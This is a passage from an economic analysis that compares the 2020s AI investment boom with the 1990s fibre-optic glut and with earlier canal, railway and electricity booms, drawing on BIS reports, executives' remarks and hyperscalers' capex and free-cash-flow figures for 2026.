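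This looks like the second data centre in the BIS-style example at the start, except that there were twenty of them. Counting companies can exaggerate how much they built. Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, used company filings and press releases to trace who owned each route. Many firms had bought long-term rights to use a rival's fibre or the pipe that held it, or had swapped rights with each other, so two companies could each advertise a bigger network without digging.

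| | 1995 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Route miles that national networks reported | 96,000 | 396,000 |
| Route miles that they owned | 93,000 | 211,000 |

The networks appeared to have grown fourfold in six years, but the mileage that companies owned had grown by a factor of about 2.3. There were 19 national networks by 2001. Measured by owned mileage, the industry was about as concentrated as one with eight equal firms, which is still a lot of competitors for an industry with such high fixed costs.

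Hogendorn also tested whether companies built to pre-empt their rivals. He used a method that Gilbert and Lieberman had developed for the chemical industry to examine what makes a company expand substantially in a given year. If firms are pre-empting each other, an expansion by one should discourage others, and firms should care little about keeping their market shares. He found some evidence of this for total mileage, where small networks seem to have pre-empted large ones, but much less for mileage that companies owned. He concluded that only the leasing and swapping had been excessive.

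That conclusion seems too favourable to the builders. The study has only about a hundred observations, and several results change with the definition of a substantial expansion. It also tests only for pre-emption, which is one kind of race. The firms in the square-root example overinvest without deterring anyone. Hogendorn's test would count a company that built because its rivals were building as evidence against pre-emption, even though this is the behaviour the BIS is worried about.

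### How much fibre was dark

The Deseret News article *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported in June 2001 that in two years companies around the world had laid 100 million miles of optical fibre and spent $35 billion on their networks. The mileage counts every strand, so a one-mile cable with 100 strands adds 100 miles. Only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active. The unused strands became known as dark fibre because they carried no light.

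Other estimates varied. The investment bank Merrill Lynch put worldwide use at under 9%, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002). *An unsolved mystery*, in Laser Focus World, reported an estimate by the research firm TeleGeography that 10% of fibres carried traffic and only 10% of the channels in those fibres were lit. On that measure, companies were using about 1% of what the fibre could carry with enough equipment attached.

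The industry disputed such figures. In Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*, representatives of the fibre maker OFS Fitel complained that analysts had misread the research and didn't understand how networks used fibre. The consulting firm TeleChoice found that more than 63% of routes between major US cities were at or near capacity. But Photonics Media's *Is Fiber Glut Real?* (2001) names Williams Communications, which had built some of the networks, as TeleChoice's top telecoms client.

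Both sides could be right, because TeleChoice counted the equipment already running on a route and the analysts counted every strand in the ground. Laying spare strands is often sensible. Suppose digging a trench costs $100,000 a mile and each strand costs $300 a mile. A company that needs five strands can lay another 95 for $28,500 a mile. If there is more than about a 30% chance that it would otherwise have to dig again, the spare strands are worth buying, even if the company uses only 5% of its fibre for years.

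The waste came from digging twenty trenches between the same cities when the spare fibre strands in one or two could have carried everybody's traffic. A low percentage of lit fibre is therefore rather poor evidence of overinvestment, much weaker than the number of parallel routes.

Better equipment made the glut last longer. The best systems could send 20 times as much data down a fibre in 2000 as in 1996, and Doms's figures imply that this capacity kept growing by about 60% a year after that. If 5% of strands are lit and traffic doubles every year, companies will need all the strands in just over four years. But if each strand can also carry 60% more data every year, the number of strands needed grows by only 25% a year, and filling the network takes more than 13 years.

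Most network companies were still building in March 2001, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Laying down the line* (2001), although the research firm Adventis expected 40% of US capacity to be idle in 2004.

### The bust and the recession of 2001

Telecoms companies cut their capital expenditure from $121 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two large network builders, went bankrupt. AT&T, Sprint, Qwest and Level 3 avoided bankruptcy, so Hogendorn's claim that almost all of the 19 national networks were in bankruptcy in 2002 is overstated. Equipment makers suffered too, partly because they had lent customers money to buy their products. Noam (2006) puts the industry's debts worldwide at more than $1 trillion and the fall in its stock market value at $4 trillion.

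The link between the end of the boom and a recession is clearer for the 1990s boom than for the earlier cases. Share prices fell from March 2000, and the recession began in March 2001. Technology investment added about three-quarters of a percentage point to US growth in 2000, but it shrank in 2001 and subtracted 0.4 points. Overall growth slowed by around three points, so this swing accounts for more than a third of the slowdown. The recession would have caused some of the fall in investment, but the Federal Reserve's model still predicted that technology spending would grow in 2001.

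Doms estimates that telecoms companies accounted for more than two-thirds of the fall in technology spending in 2001 and nearly all of it in 2002. Even so, the recession was mild, lasting eight months, and technology investment was growing strongly again by 2003.

Investors bore most of the losses from overinvestment in telecoms networks, and internet users got cheaper connections. When a company went bankrupt, its fibre stayed in the ground, and a new owner who bought it cheaply could charge less than the builder would have needed to. Odlyzko found in 2003 that internet traffic was still close to doubling each year, so demand for the networks kept growing after many of their first owners had failed.

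The fibre boom is the only one of these cases that fits all three meanings of overinvestment. Returns were terrible, the main demand forecast was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand, and rivals duplicated each other's routes on a scale no single owner would have chosen. It is harder to say how much duplication there would have been with an honest traffic forecast, since ten or fifteen of those companies might never have come to Chicago if they had expected traffic to double once a year.

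## Measuring the AI boom against earlier ones

BIS economists measured the AI boom in two ways in 2026, with quite different results. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, compared AI investment with the size of the economy and judged it "not particularly large by historical standards". The annual report in June compared investment with its own earlier level and said the boom resembled the four precedents in scale and pace.

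### Growth since the trough

For each boom, the BIS graph starts at the low point of investment before the boom and shows later investment as a multiple of that level. A value of three means investment has tripled. The graph's notes list what each line measures.

| Boom | What the line measures | Trough |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | Spending on canal construction in the United States | 1835 |
| Railways | All investment in Great Britain, adjusted for inflation | 1843 |
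| 1920s | All private fixed investment in the United States | 1921 |
| Dotcom | US private investment in information processing equipment and software | 1995 |
| AI | Hyperscalers' capex | 2023 |

The AI line shows investment by a handful of fast-growing companies, while the railway line shows investment across all of Britain, including in houses and cotton mills. If a country invests £100 million a year, £5 million of it in railways, and railway spending rises tenfold while nothing else changes, total investment reaches £145 million and the graph shows a rise of only 45%. Something like this probably happened in Britain. Parliament authorised fifty times as many miles of railway in 1846 as in 1843, which gives a rough idea of how much railway growth can be obscured in a national total.

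The 1920s line has the same problem, since electricity companies made only a small part of the investment it measures. It also starts in 1921, when the United States was in a severe recession, so some of the later growth was recovery.

The AI boom barely shows up in private fixed investment, the measure the BIS used for the 1920s. Wachter and Wachter put US private fixed investment at about $4.7 trillion in 2022 and project $5.5 trillion for 2026, an increase of 17%. They expect capital expenditure by the five largest hyperscalers to grow almost fivefold over the same period, from $155 billion to $755 billion.

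Canals are the fairest comparison with AI on this graph, because each line shows spending on one kind of project. Canal investment rose about fourfold between 1835 and 1840, according to Cranmer's figures. The hyperscalers' capex was $150 billion in 2023, so $755 billion would be a fivefold rise in three years.

The choice of base year also exaggerates the growth in canal spending. Americans had already spent $7.8 million on canals in 1828, during an earlier wave of building, and the 1840 peak was less than double that. The hyperscalers had no comparable slump before 2023, as their capex was only slightly higher in 2022. AI investment has therefore grown unusually fast, although most of the graph is a poor way to show it.

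Parts of the dotcom boom grew quickly too. Listed telecoms companies raised their capital spending 2.6-fold between 1995 and 2000, and venture capital for start-ups grew more than fivefold in two years. Neither increase is visible in the BIS's line because it averages them with computer purchases by ordinary businesses.

None of these lines can show whether companies were racing. New rivals and stronger demand can raise investment by the same amount, as in the square-root example, but only new rivals push it above the level that is best for the sector.

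### Size relative to the economy

Suppose investment in one technology rises from 0.1% of GDP to 0.5%, while investment in another rises from 2% to 4%. The first grows fivefold and the second only doubles, but the second adds 2% of GDP to spending, five times the 0.4% that the first adds. If both booms collapsed, the second collapse would do far more damage to builders, suppliers and their workers.

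Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) said the BIS report showed that AI had "dwarfed past bubbles", including railways and the internet. If this claim was based on the graph of multiples, it confuses fast growth with size.

Aldasoro and colleagues compared the booms as shares of GDP. They estimated that by mid-2025 Americans were spending about 1% of GDP on data centres, the equipment inside them and factories for chips and other hardware. Investment in information technology had risen by twice as much during the dotcom boom. Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's mining boom, which ended in 2012, were more than five times as large as the AI boom.

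These comparisons also mix broad and narrow series. The Japanese figure covers all private investment except housing, so it includes car factories as well as offices. A broad series dilutes the fast-growing part, which makes a boom look smaller when economists measure growth in multiples. It usually makes the boom look larger when they measure the increase as a share of GDP, because other investment tends to rise in good times too.

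AI also looks larger on a broader measure. Aldasoro and colleagues found that total US investment in IT, including software and ordinary office computers, had reached 5% of GDP, above its previous peak in 2000. Much of that spending is routine and would continue without AI. They also point out that most of the investment in the 1990s came from companies that used the technology, whereas most of it now comes from companies that produce it. The hyperscalers are therefore more like the fibre builders of 1999, who were counting on future customers, than like a bank that bought computers for its own staff.

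The January comparison was soon out of date. Wachter and Wachter's forecast of $755 billion in capex for 2026 is 2.4% of a US GDP of about $31.5 trillion, up from roughly 0.5% in 2023. But the companies report worldwide capex, so dividing it by US GDP exaggerates the boom's size in the United States.

*AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports that the research firm TS Lombard expects more than 80% of this year's $800 billion of global AI spending to take place in the United States. As a rough correction, if a fifth of the hyperscalers' capex falls elsewhere, that removes about $150 billion and leaves 1.9% of GDP. With the same split in 2023, the increase is about 1.5 percentage points, or three-quarters of the dotcom increase, compared with the half that Aldasoro and colleagues found. If the five companies spend $1,090 billion in 2027, as Wachter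 and Wachter estimate, AI will overtake the dotcom boom on this measure.

Official statistics give a lower figure. In July, *AI and the global economy* put US spending on data centres and IT factories at 0.8% of GDP, and Australia's at over 1%. The figure from company accounts is higher partly because it includes Amazon's warehouses and other projects unrelated to AI. The statistics may also miss some of the equipment. In January, the BIS economists estimated equipment by multiplying the cost of data centre buildings by three, a rule of thumb that could be too low for buildings full of expensive AI chips. I think either figure could be off by more than half a percentage point.

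The table shows peak spending on each technology as a share of national output. For AI, it uses the hyperscalers' estimated spending in the US. The calculations use US output of about $1.6 billion in 1840 and $10.3 trillion in 2000.

| Spending | Year | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | 8% |
| American railways | early 1870s | nearly 5% |
| US IT equipment and software | 2000 | 4% |
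| Hyperscalers in the United States | 2026 (forecast) | 1.9% |
| US telecoms companies | 2000 | 1.2% |
| US canals | 1840 | 0.9% |
| US electricity companies | late 1920s | under 1% |

Canals are near the bottom here, even though spending on them had quadrupled in five years. The figure for American railways comes from Fortune (2026), but other estimates differ. Advisor Perspectives (2025) cites estimates of 6% for railways in the late 1800s and 1% for telecoms, while Wachter and Wachter put the telecoms peak at about 1.5%. On any of these figures, the hyperscalers' spending is larger than that of the fibre boom and much smaller than that of either railway boom.

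In January, a BIS bulletin called the AI boom unremarkable. Six months later, the BIS working paper *The AI investment race* called it one of the largest technology-driven investment booms in US history. The conclusions differ partly because the working paper compared AI only with American technology booms, while the bulletin also included property, mining and oil. AI spending had also grown a great deal in the meantime.

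AI investment may still stand out for its speed. A chart by the fund manager Vanguard shows it rising by about 1.1% of GDP in less than four years, generally faster than in the four earlier investment cycles plotted. Fast growth gives companies less time to find out whether customers will pay before they commit to building more.

### What happened after earlier booms

Aldasoro and colleagues also looked at what happened when six earlier booms ended: the dotcom boom, Japanese commercial property, Australian mining, Canadian oil and two American oil booms. Economic growth was on average more than one percentage point lower in the year after a boom than during it. The drop was largest after the dotcom boom, even though that boom was small relative to GDP.

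Growth is likely to slow somewhat after a boom even if the boom's end has no effect, because it is being compared with growth in unusually good years. A separate event can also both end a boom and slow the economy. The first American oil boom ended in 1981, when the Federal Reserve was keeping interest rates very high to bring down inflation, and economists usually blame those rates for the recession that followed.

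The size of a boom alone appears to be a poor guide to the damage it does when it ends. Relative to GDP, Australia's mining boom was more than five times as large as the AI boom was in mid-2025, but the country had no recession between 1991 and 2020. The dotcom boom was much smaller and ended in a recession. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that a large fall in share prices could make the end of the AI boom worse than their averages suggest.

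They found little sign that booms led to faster growth over the following five years. But the investment may still have raised the level of output. If an economy normally grows by 2% a year, grows by 4% during a five-year boom and then returns to 2%, its output remains about 10% higher than it would have been without the boom. After the dotcom boom, American output per hour grew faster than before, although the economy as a whole slowed.

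Growth could slow well before hyperscalers cut their spending. An increase from $381 billion in 2025 to $755 billion in 2026 adds spending equal to about 1.2% of US GDP. If the companies spent $755 billion again in 2027, their investment would add nothing further to growth. The effect on US growth would be smaller than 1.2 percentage points, because some of the money goes abroad and American data centres use a lot of imported equipment.

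The annual report claims that falls in investment caused recessions after all four of the historical booms it examines, a stronger claim than the January bulletin makes. Only the dotcom boom clearly supports it. The timing is wrong for canals and railways, and electricity companies were too small to have caused a recession.

### Booms without a bust

The BIS titled its graph "Boom-bust cycles are a regular feature of past major innovations", but its four examples of booms that ended badly can't show how often booms end that way. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch compare this kind of mistake to studying only racehorses that won the Triple Crown. If most of the winners ate oats, a trainer might conclude that oats make horses fast, without noticing that the losers ate them too.

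Even four booms chosen at random would be weak evidence of how often technology booms end in recession. If half of them did, all four booms in a random sample would have ended in recession about 6% of the time. If 70% did, this would happen 24% of the time. The BIS's four are famous largely because of how they ended, so they are even weaker evidence.

The BIS left out the American canal wave of the 1820s, although Cranmer's data cover it. Investment halved in 1831, when builders had finished or nearly finished most of their projects. Cranmer considers the canals of this wave by far the most successful, based on their profits and how long they stayed in use. The BIS also left out the British railway boom of the 1830s, which was profitable for investors.

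Some of the missing booms ended badly, however. Fortune describes three booms and busts in American railway construction between 1869 and 1896. Wachter and Wachter consider American railways the closest precedent for AI, and they emphasise that the network kept growing through these cycles, from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Owners eventually abandoned about 63% of that mileage, but only decades later, after cars and motorways had taken the traffic. Whether this history counts as one long success or three failures depends on the period considered.

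*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, not only those that failed. It tested whether shares in the companies behind each innovation rose rapidly and then fell. This happened with nearly three-quarters of the innovations, which supports the BIS's view that such cycles are common, though about a quarter had none.

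The economics website EconoFact distinguishes financial bubbles, in which investors bid up the price of assets, from overbuilding, in which companies build more infrastructure than anyone currently needs. The study by Sorescu and colleagues implies more than 35 share-price bubbles, far more than the number of recessions that economists attribute to technology investment. Most of those bubbles must therefore have burst without causing a recession.

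Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 innovations from 1850 to 1970, including some, such as lasers and polyester, that had no boom and bust. They then tested their conclusions on 30 more recent technologies. They found that a bubble is more likely when nobody knows how companies will make money from a technology, when investors can buy shares in companies that depend on it, when there is a persuasive story about its future, and when many inexperienced investors are in the market.

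Rivalry for market share can be part of the story that persuades investors, as it was for dotcom start-ups, but it is not one of their four factors. Their comparison of electric lighting in Cleveland and London suggests that competition isn't enough to produce a bubble. Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with arc lamps in 1879, and his success attracted many competitors. Wealthy local businessmen financed most of them and rarely sold their shares, and no bubble followed.

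In London, companies using the same Brush system received exclusive territories, so they had less local competition. Yet their shares soared and then crashed in the spring of 1882. Small investors could trade easily on the London exchange and had up to two weeks to pay. A comparison of two cities isn't conclusive, but here the bubble formed where the companies had more protection from rivals.

Dating a boom is also much easier once it is over. The BIS dates the start of the dotcom boom to 1995 in its annual report and to 1994 in its January bulletin, although both use the same type of investment. The past booms it studies lasted roughly four to eight years from trough to peak, so the AI boom would peak between 2027 and 2031 if it followed the same pattern. A technology can look like a failure before recovering. Shares in Alexander Graham Bell's telephone company doubled to $296 between October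 1881 and March 1883, then fell to $150 by the summer of 1884. They were back above $200 by the late 1880s, though an investor in 1884 might well have concluded that the telephone boom was over.

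## Company evidence: are firms racing, and do returns lag spending?

The BIS gave no evidence that executives expect a winner-take-most market, but several executives have discussed their spending publicly. Their companies' third-quarter 2026 results also show how much of that spending they have recovered so far.

### What executives have said

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was far greater for Google than the risk of investing too much. He said that if the company built more than it needed, it could use the equipment elsewhere in its business. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that Meta would run a bigger risk by being too slow to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

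That reasoning can make sense for one company but waste money when several follow it. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that superintelligence arrives soon, and the company that is ready for it gains $2 trillion. The expected gain from being ready is $400 billion, so a company with no rivals would risk $200 billion. If five companies each risk that much, they spend $1 trillion in total for the same expected gain of $400 billion. Each would do better to drop out if it knew that the other four would continue, but it may stay in because it hopes they will give up first.

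Other executives sounded more worried about overbuilding. In February 2025 Satya Nadella of Microsoft predicted that companies would build too much computing capacity and its price would fall, and he said he looked forward to leasing some of it. In August 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters that investors as a whole were too excited about AI and that somebody would lose a phenomenal amount of money. He also said OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

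Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said at a New York Times conference in December 2025 that a lab has to order computing power long before it knows how much revenue it will have, because a data centre takes a year or two to build. He said a lab that orders too little has to send customers to its competitors, while one that orders too much may go bankrupt. He thought some other companies were taking reckless risks.

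Part of this dilemma would exist even without rivals, because a monopolist would also have to guess next year's demand. But if a monopolist guessed too low, its customers would have to wait, whereas Anthropic's can go to OpenAI. A company with competitors therefore loses more by building too little, and will lean towards building too much.

In October 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors it might be more convenient to spread the investment over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). He said on the same call that Amazon had to invest to keep its leading position, according to a Chinese financial site (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). In the BIS model, only a company without rivals is free to delay investment.

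These statements are decent evidence that fear of falling behind is one motive. They don't show how strong it is, because no executive has said how much less their company would spend if its rivals cut back. Executives also have a reason to make heavy spending sound unavoidable to shareholders, who do ask about the race. *Google is not losing the AI race* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Pichai conceded that Google needed to improve at coding but rejected claims that it was losing.

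### Will a few companies dominate?

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) worry that the market for AI models could tip towards a few companies. Training a leading model is very expensive, serving one more customer is comparatively cheap, and a single general model can do many different jobs. For example, if training costs $5 billion, a lab with ten million customers has to recover $500 from each, while a lab with one million has to recover $5,000. The larger lab can therefore charge less and attract more customers. However, Korinek and Vipra also describe fierce competition among the leading labs.

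So far no lab has pulled far ahead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best private models by only some months. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a lab charges $13 for a task that only its model can do, a year later rivals may be able to do it for $1. The lab can keep charging high prices only by staying ahead, so it has to keep investing even if it never becomes dominant.

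Jassy expects six to eight comparable leading models to coexist within two or three years, and most businesses to use several of them, 鲍 reports. Amazon's Bedrock service already offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic along with open-weight models from the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, according to Amazon (2026). Because Amazon sells competing models, it has an interest in no single one becoming dominant, but its customers do have a choice.

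The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of today's AI, argues that investors will be ruined because AI companies are "building more or less the same product". *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) summarises his case. The companies have to cut prices while still paying for ever larger data centres, and their margins are low or negative. Marcus compares them to airlines, which carry millions of passengers and have rarely made much money. He also points out that American companies are turning to cheaper Chinese models, and Microsoft was considering one from DeepSeek for its Copilot software.

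Marcus shares the BIS's fear of overinvestment but, unlike the BIS, does not think there are dominant positions to win. If he is right, the companies are repeating the dotcom start-ups' mistake, and losses would come from bad forecasts as well as from rivalry.

The cloud businesses' margins are much higher than those of airlines. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 39%. Amazon's figures imply a margin of about 35% a year earlier. Google Cloud's margin was 36%, according to the Chinese report *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026).

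Marcus's argument is mainly about AI models, however, and AWS and Google Cloud mostly earn their money by renting out computers, whichever lab is ahead. If labs compete by training ever larger models, they will rent more computers, so the race could make the cloud companies richer and the labs poorer. Meta builds its own models, and its statements to investors suggest that one of them, Muse, isn't profitable yet. Meta said Muse is very compute-intensive to run, but it expects efficiency to improve more than tenfold over the next year, which it says will make Muse profitable once it has enough revenue.

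The labs' customers have still been willing to pay. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counted $100 billion of combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. The two labs could hardly earn that much if close substitutes available to download had already destroyed all their pricing power. But Todd's figure leaves out what the labs spent to earn that revenue, so it doesn't show whether they made a profit.

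### Waiting customers and businesses to defend

In its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* in February 2026, Alphabet said it planned to invest $175–185 billion that year to meet customer demand and take advantage of growing opportunities. It later raised the plan to $195–205 billion. Companies make similar claims in every boom, but growth in cloud revenue supports this one. In the third quarter, revenue rose by 39% at AWS, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud.

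The three businesses together earned about $110 billion in the quarter, compared with about $71 billion a year before. AWS's share of the total fell from 47% to 42%, even though Amazon was spending the most. If AWS had kept its share, it would have earned about $5 billion more. That is small beside the $39 billion by which the whole market grew, so most of its rivals' growth did not come at Amazon's expense. (The comparison is rough, because each company counts different products as cloud revenue.)

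When every data centre is full, a new one mostly serves customers who would otherwise have had to wait, so it takes little business from rivals. Once there is enough capacity for everyone, a new one can fill up only by winning customers from others or by cutting prices. A low level of business stealing in 2026 therefore doesn't rule out a high level in 2029, when many of the data centres now under construction will be open.

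Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported that Google Cloud grew 82% in the second quarter. Growth then jumped to 103%, partly because Google had begun selling systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, reports that these sales were "a meaningful contributor". This part of the growth may be harder to repeat, because customers pay once for a chip they buy but every month for one they rent.

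Alphabet also has an existing business to protect. Its search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, when it reached $63.4 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that some investors fear people will ask AI instead of searching the web, which would leave Google with fewer advertisements to sell.

Defensive spending can be rational for a company and still create very little value. For example, if Alphabet would otherwise lose $60 billion of profit to a rival's AI assistant, spending $50 billion on its own assistant to prevent that would leave it $10 billion better off. But the rival would have earned the $60 billion, so the $50 billion is a loss for the two companies together unless Alphabet's assistant also attracts new business or serves people better. Gilbert and Newbery describe a similar case,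 in which a monopolist pays to keep a rival out. Such spending never shows up as idle capacity, and it might not show up as new revenue either.

Meta is different because it earns nearly all its money from advertising and has no large cloud business. It uses AI to choose which advertisements people see. Third-quarter revenue rose by 26% to $64.6 billion, and part of that growth may be a return on its AI investment, though nobody outside Meta can tell how much. Operating profit, excluding $9.9 billion of legal costs, rose by only 11%, while capex rose by 80%.

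### Spending and free cash flow

The table shows capex by calendar year and third-quarter results for 2026, in billions of dollars. The 2026 plans and quarterly capex come from Fitzgerald, and the quarterly free cash flow comes from 王. Figures for earlier years come from company accounts. The table leaves out Oracle, whose financial year ends in May.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (plan) | Capex, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
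|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78 | 128 | 220 | 78.7 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | 170 | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Total | 246 | 409 | 720–740 | 210.2 | −26.1 |

Microsoft's figures include equipment on long leases, so totals differ somewhat from counts of cash purchases alone. On any count, the four companies will have roughly tripled their spending in two years. Their capital spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier, while cloud revenue at the three that sell cloud services grew by 56%.

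Amazon's accounts show the fall in free cash flow most clearly. It dropped from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, then to minus $7.6 billion in the year to June 2026 and minus $42.4 billion in the year to September. Amazon's operations brought in 29% more cash in the year to September than in the year before, but its spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, far more than the extra cash it earned.

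Alphabet's capex in the third quarter equalled 121% of its operating cash flow. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes. Part of the shortfall came from a $5.2 billion European fine and a growing stock of TPUs rather than from data centres. The rating agency S&P expects six large AI spenders, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

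The BIS graph of hyperscalers' finances compares capex with revenue instead. It plots the five companies' average ratio since 2021 alongside the long-run average for all large and small American companies outside finance, and it shows how much debt the five issued. Its 2026 figures are forecasts. The graph uses a simple average, so Oracle counts as much as Amazon. If one company spends 80% of its $60 billion revenue on capex and another spends 30% of its $700 billion, their simple average is 55%, but capex is only 34% of their combined revenue.

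Capex has still risen a great deal as a share of revenue at individual companies. Amazon's was about 12% of revenue in 2024 and 39% in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's rose from 15% to roughly 41% and Meta's from 24% to 54%. Amazon's ratio would be much higher without its retail business. Fitzgerald puts AWS capex alone at $51.1 billion in the quarter, more than AWS's entire sales.

Negative free cash flow doesn't prove that the investment is bad. Suppose a company builds a $10 billion data centre every year, and each one brings in $2.3 billion a year for six years after it opens, a return of about 10%. The company is $10 billion short in the first year and $7.7 billion short in the second, and its cash flow turns positive only in the sixth, even though every data centre was a sound investment. If the company builds more each year than the year before, its cash flow stays negative for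 longer.

Reported profits, by contrast, make a boom look better than it is, because companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it, which is called depreciation. Alphabet said about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years, and the rest on data centres that last between seven and forty. If we assume twenty years for the data centres, the quarter's $51.4 billion of capex adds only about $1.6 billion to costs in each later quarter. But if Alphabet kept spending at the same rate for six years, depreciation on servers and networking equipment alone would reach about $33 billion a quarter, compared with its third-quarter net profit of $26.2 billion.

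Profits can also include gains that don't come from customers. Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic and records income when the lab's value rises. Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026) shows that $53.4 billion of its second-quarter pre-tax income came mainly from this source. Its net income that quarter was $62.6 billion. The operating profit of AWS is a much better measure of what the data centres earn.

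Shareholders have started to object to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its third-quarter results, their worst day ever, and Amazon's fell about 7%. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after it spent less than analysts expected and still had cash left over. Alphabet's revenue and search results had also disappointed, so investors weren't reacting to capex alone. Amazon and Alphabet still said they would spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars that year. If they are racing, the pressure seems to come from each other rather than from shareholders.

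### Order backlogs and counting revenue twice

Cloud companies often sign contracts for several years of computing and record the revenue as they deliver it. Their backlog is the contracted revenue they haven't yet recorded. Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion at the end of September, up 73% in a year, and AWS's was $578 billion, more than double the year before. Railway promoters in 1845 had no such contracts and relied on traffic takers' forecasts of demand.

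The value of a backlog depends on whether customers can pay. Microsoft said in January 2026 that about 45% of its backlog, then $625 billion, came from OpenAI. An AI lab can pay bills that large only if its own revenue keeps growing very quickly or investors keep funding it.

Adding up AI companies' revenues can also count the same money twice. Suppose businesses pay a lab $10 billion for its AI models, and the lab pays a cloud company $8 billion for the computing it needs. The two companies' reported revenues add up to $18 billion, but customers outside the AI industry have paid only $10 billion. We therefore can't work out what AI brings in by simply adding the $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn to cloud revenue.

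Investors' money can make the problem worse. If the lab raises another $6 billion from investors and also spends it on computing, the cloud company reports $14 billion of revenue, which is more than final customers paid for AI. The cloud company has earned that money, and its margins may look excellent, but $6 billion of the revenue will disappear if investors lose their optimism. Some of the investors are the cloud companies themselves, through circular financing.

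To avoid double counting, we would have to subtract the labs' payments from the cloud companies' revenue, but most of these payments aren't public. Cloud growth also includes a lot of ordinary business. Jassy says customers who use more AI also buy more storage, networking and general computing from AWS. The $100 billion is probably the better guide to what people outside the industry pay for the labs' models, though it leaves out AI that Google, Microsoft and Meta build into their own products.

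Todd notes that superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, and the two labs passed that level by July. By contrast, revenue fell short of expectations for railway investors in the 1840s and fibre builders in the 1990s. However, the hyperscalers' own plans may have assumed much more AI revenue than the superforecasters predicted.

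### Shortages and long contracts

Companies are using the capacity they build, whereas most of the world's optical fibre was unused in 2001. Jassy said in October that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said demand still exceeds supply. Microsoft spent less than planned in the quarter because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and it cut its spending plan for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion.

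This is the strongest evidence against a simple comparison with the fibre boom, but companies could still be racing. The five rivals in the square-root example overinvest and still sell all their capacity, because they accept lower prices. Labs that each train a nearly identical model will also keep their chips busy. High use with high margins is more reassuring, because racing firms should eventually earn thin margins. However, a temporary shortage would also keep prices high.

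Shortages of chips and power also slow the boom. A company that can't get a grid connection until 2028 learns more about demand while it waits, so the shortages could keep hyperscalers from making some mistakes.

But scarcity also encourages the long supply contracts that worry the BIS. Suppose a cloud company needs $10 billion of capacity a year. If it buys one year at a time, it may find none available, so it signs a five-year contract for $50 billion. If demand halves after two years, the company still has to pay $10 billion a year for the last three years but needs only half the capacity, so it wastes $15 billion that it would have saved by buying year by year.

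At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and had another $152 billion of leases that hadn't started and other obligations. These total $1.08 trillion, more than five times its planned capex for 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, notes that they extend past 2031. The capex figures in the table include very little of this. If Alphabet stopped building in a bust, its capex would fall, but it would still have to pay for much of what it had ordered.

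Scarcity can also make companies order more than they need. If a company wants 100,000 chips and expects its supplier to deliver only half of any order, it may order 200,000. The supplier sees twice the real demand and builds new factories to meet it. Once supply catches up, the company either receives chips it doesn't want or cancels the excess. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of Alphabet's $924 billion reflects such over-ordering.

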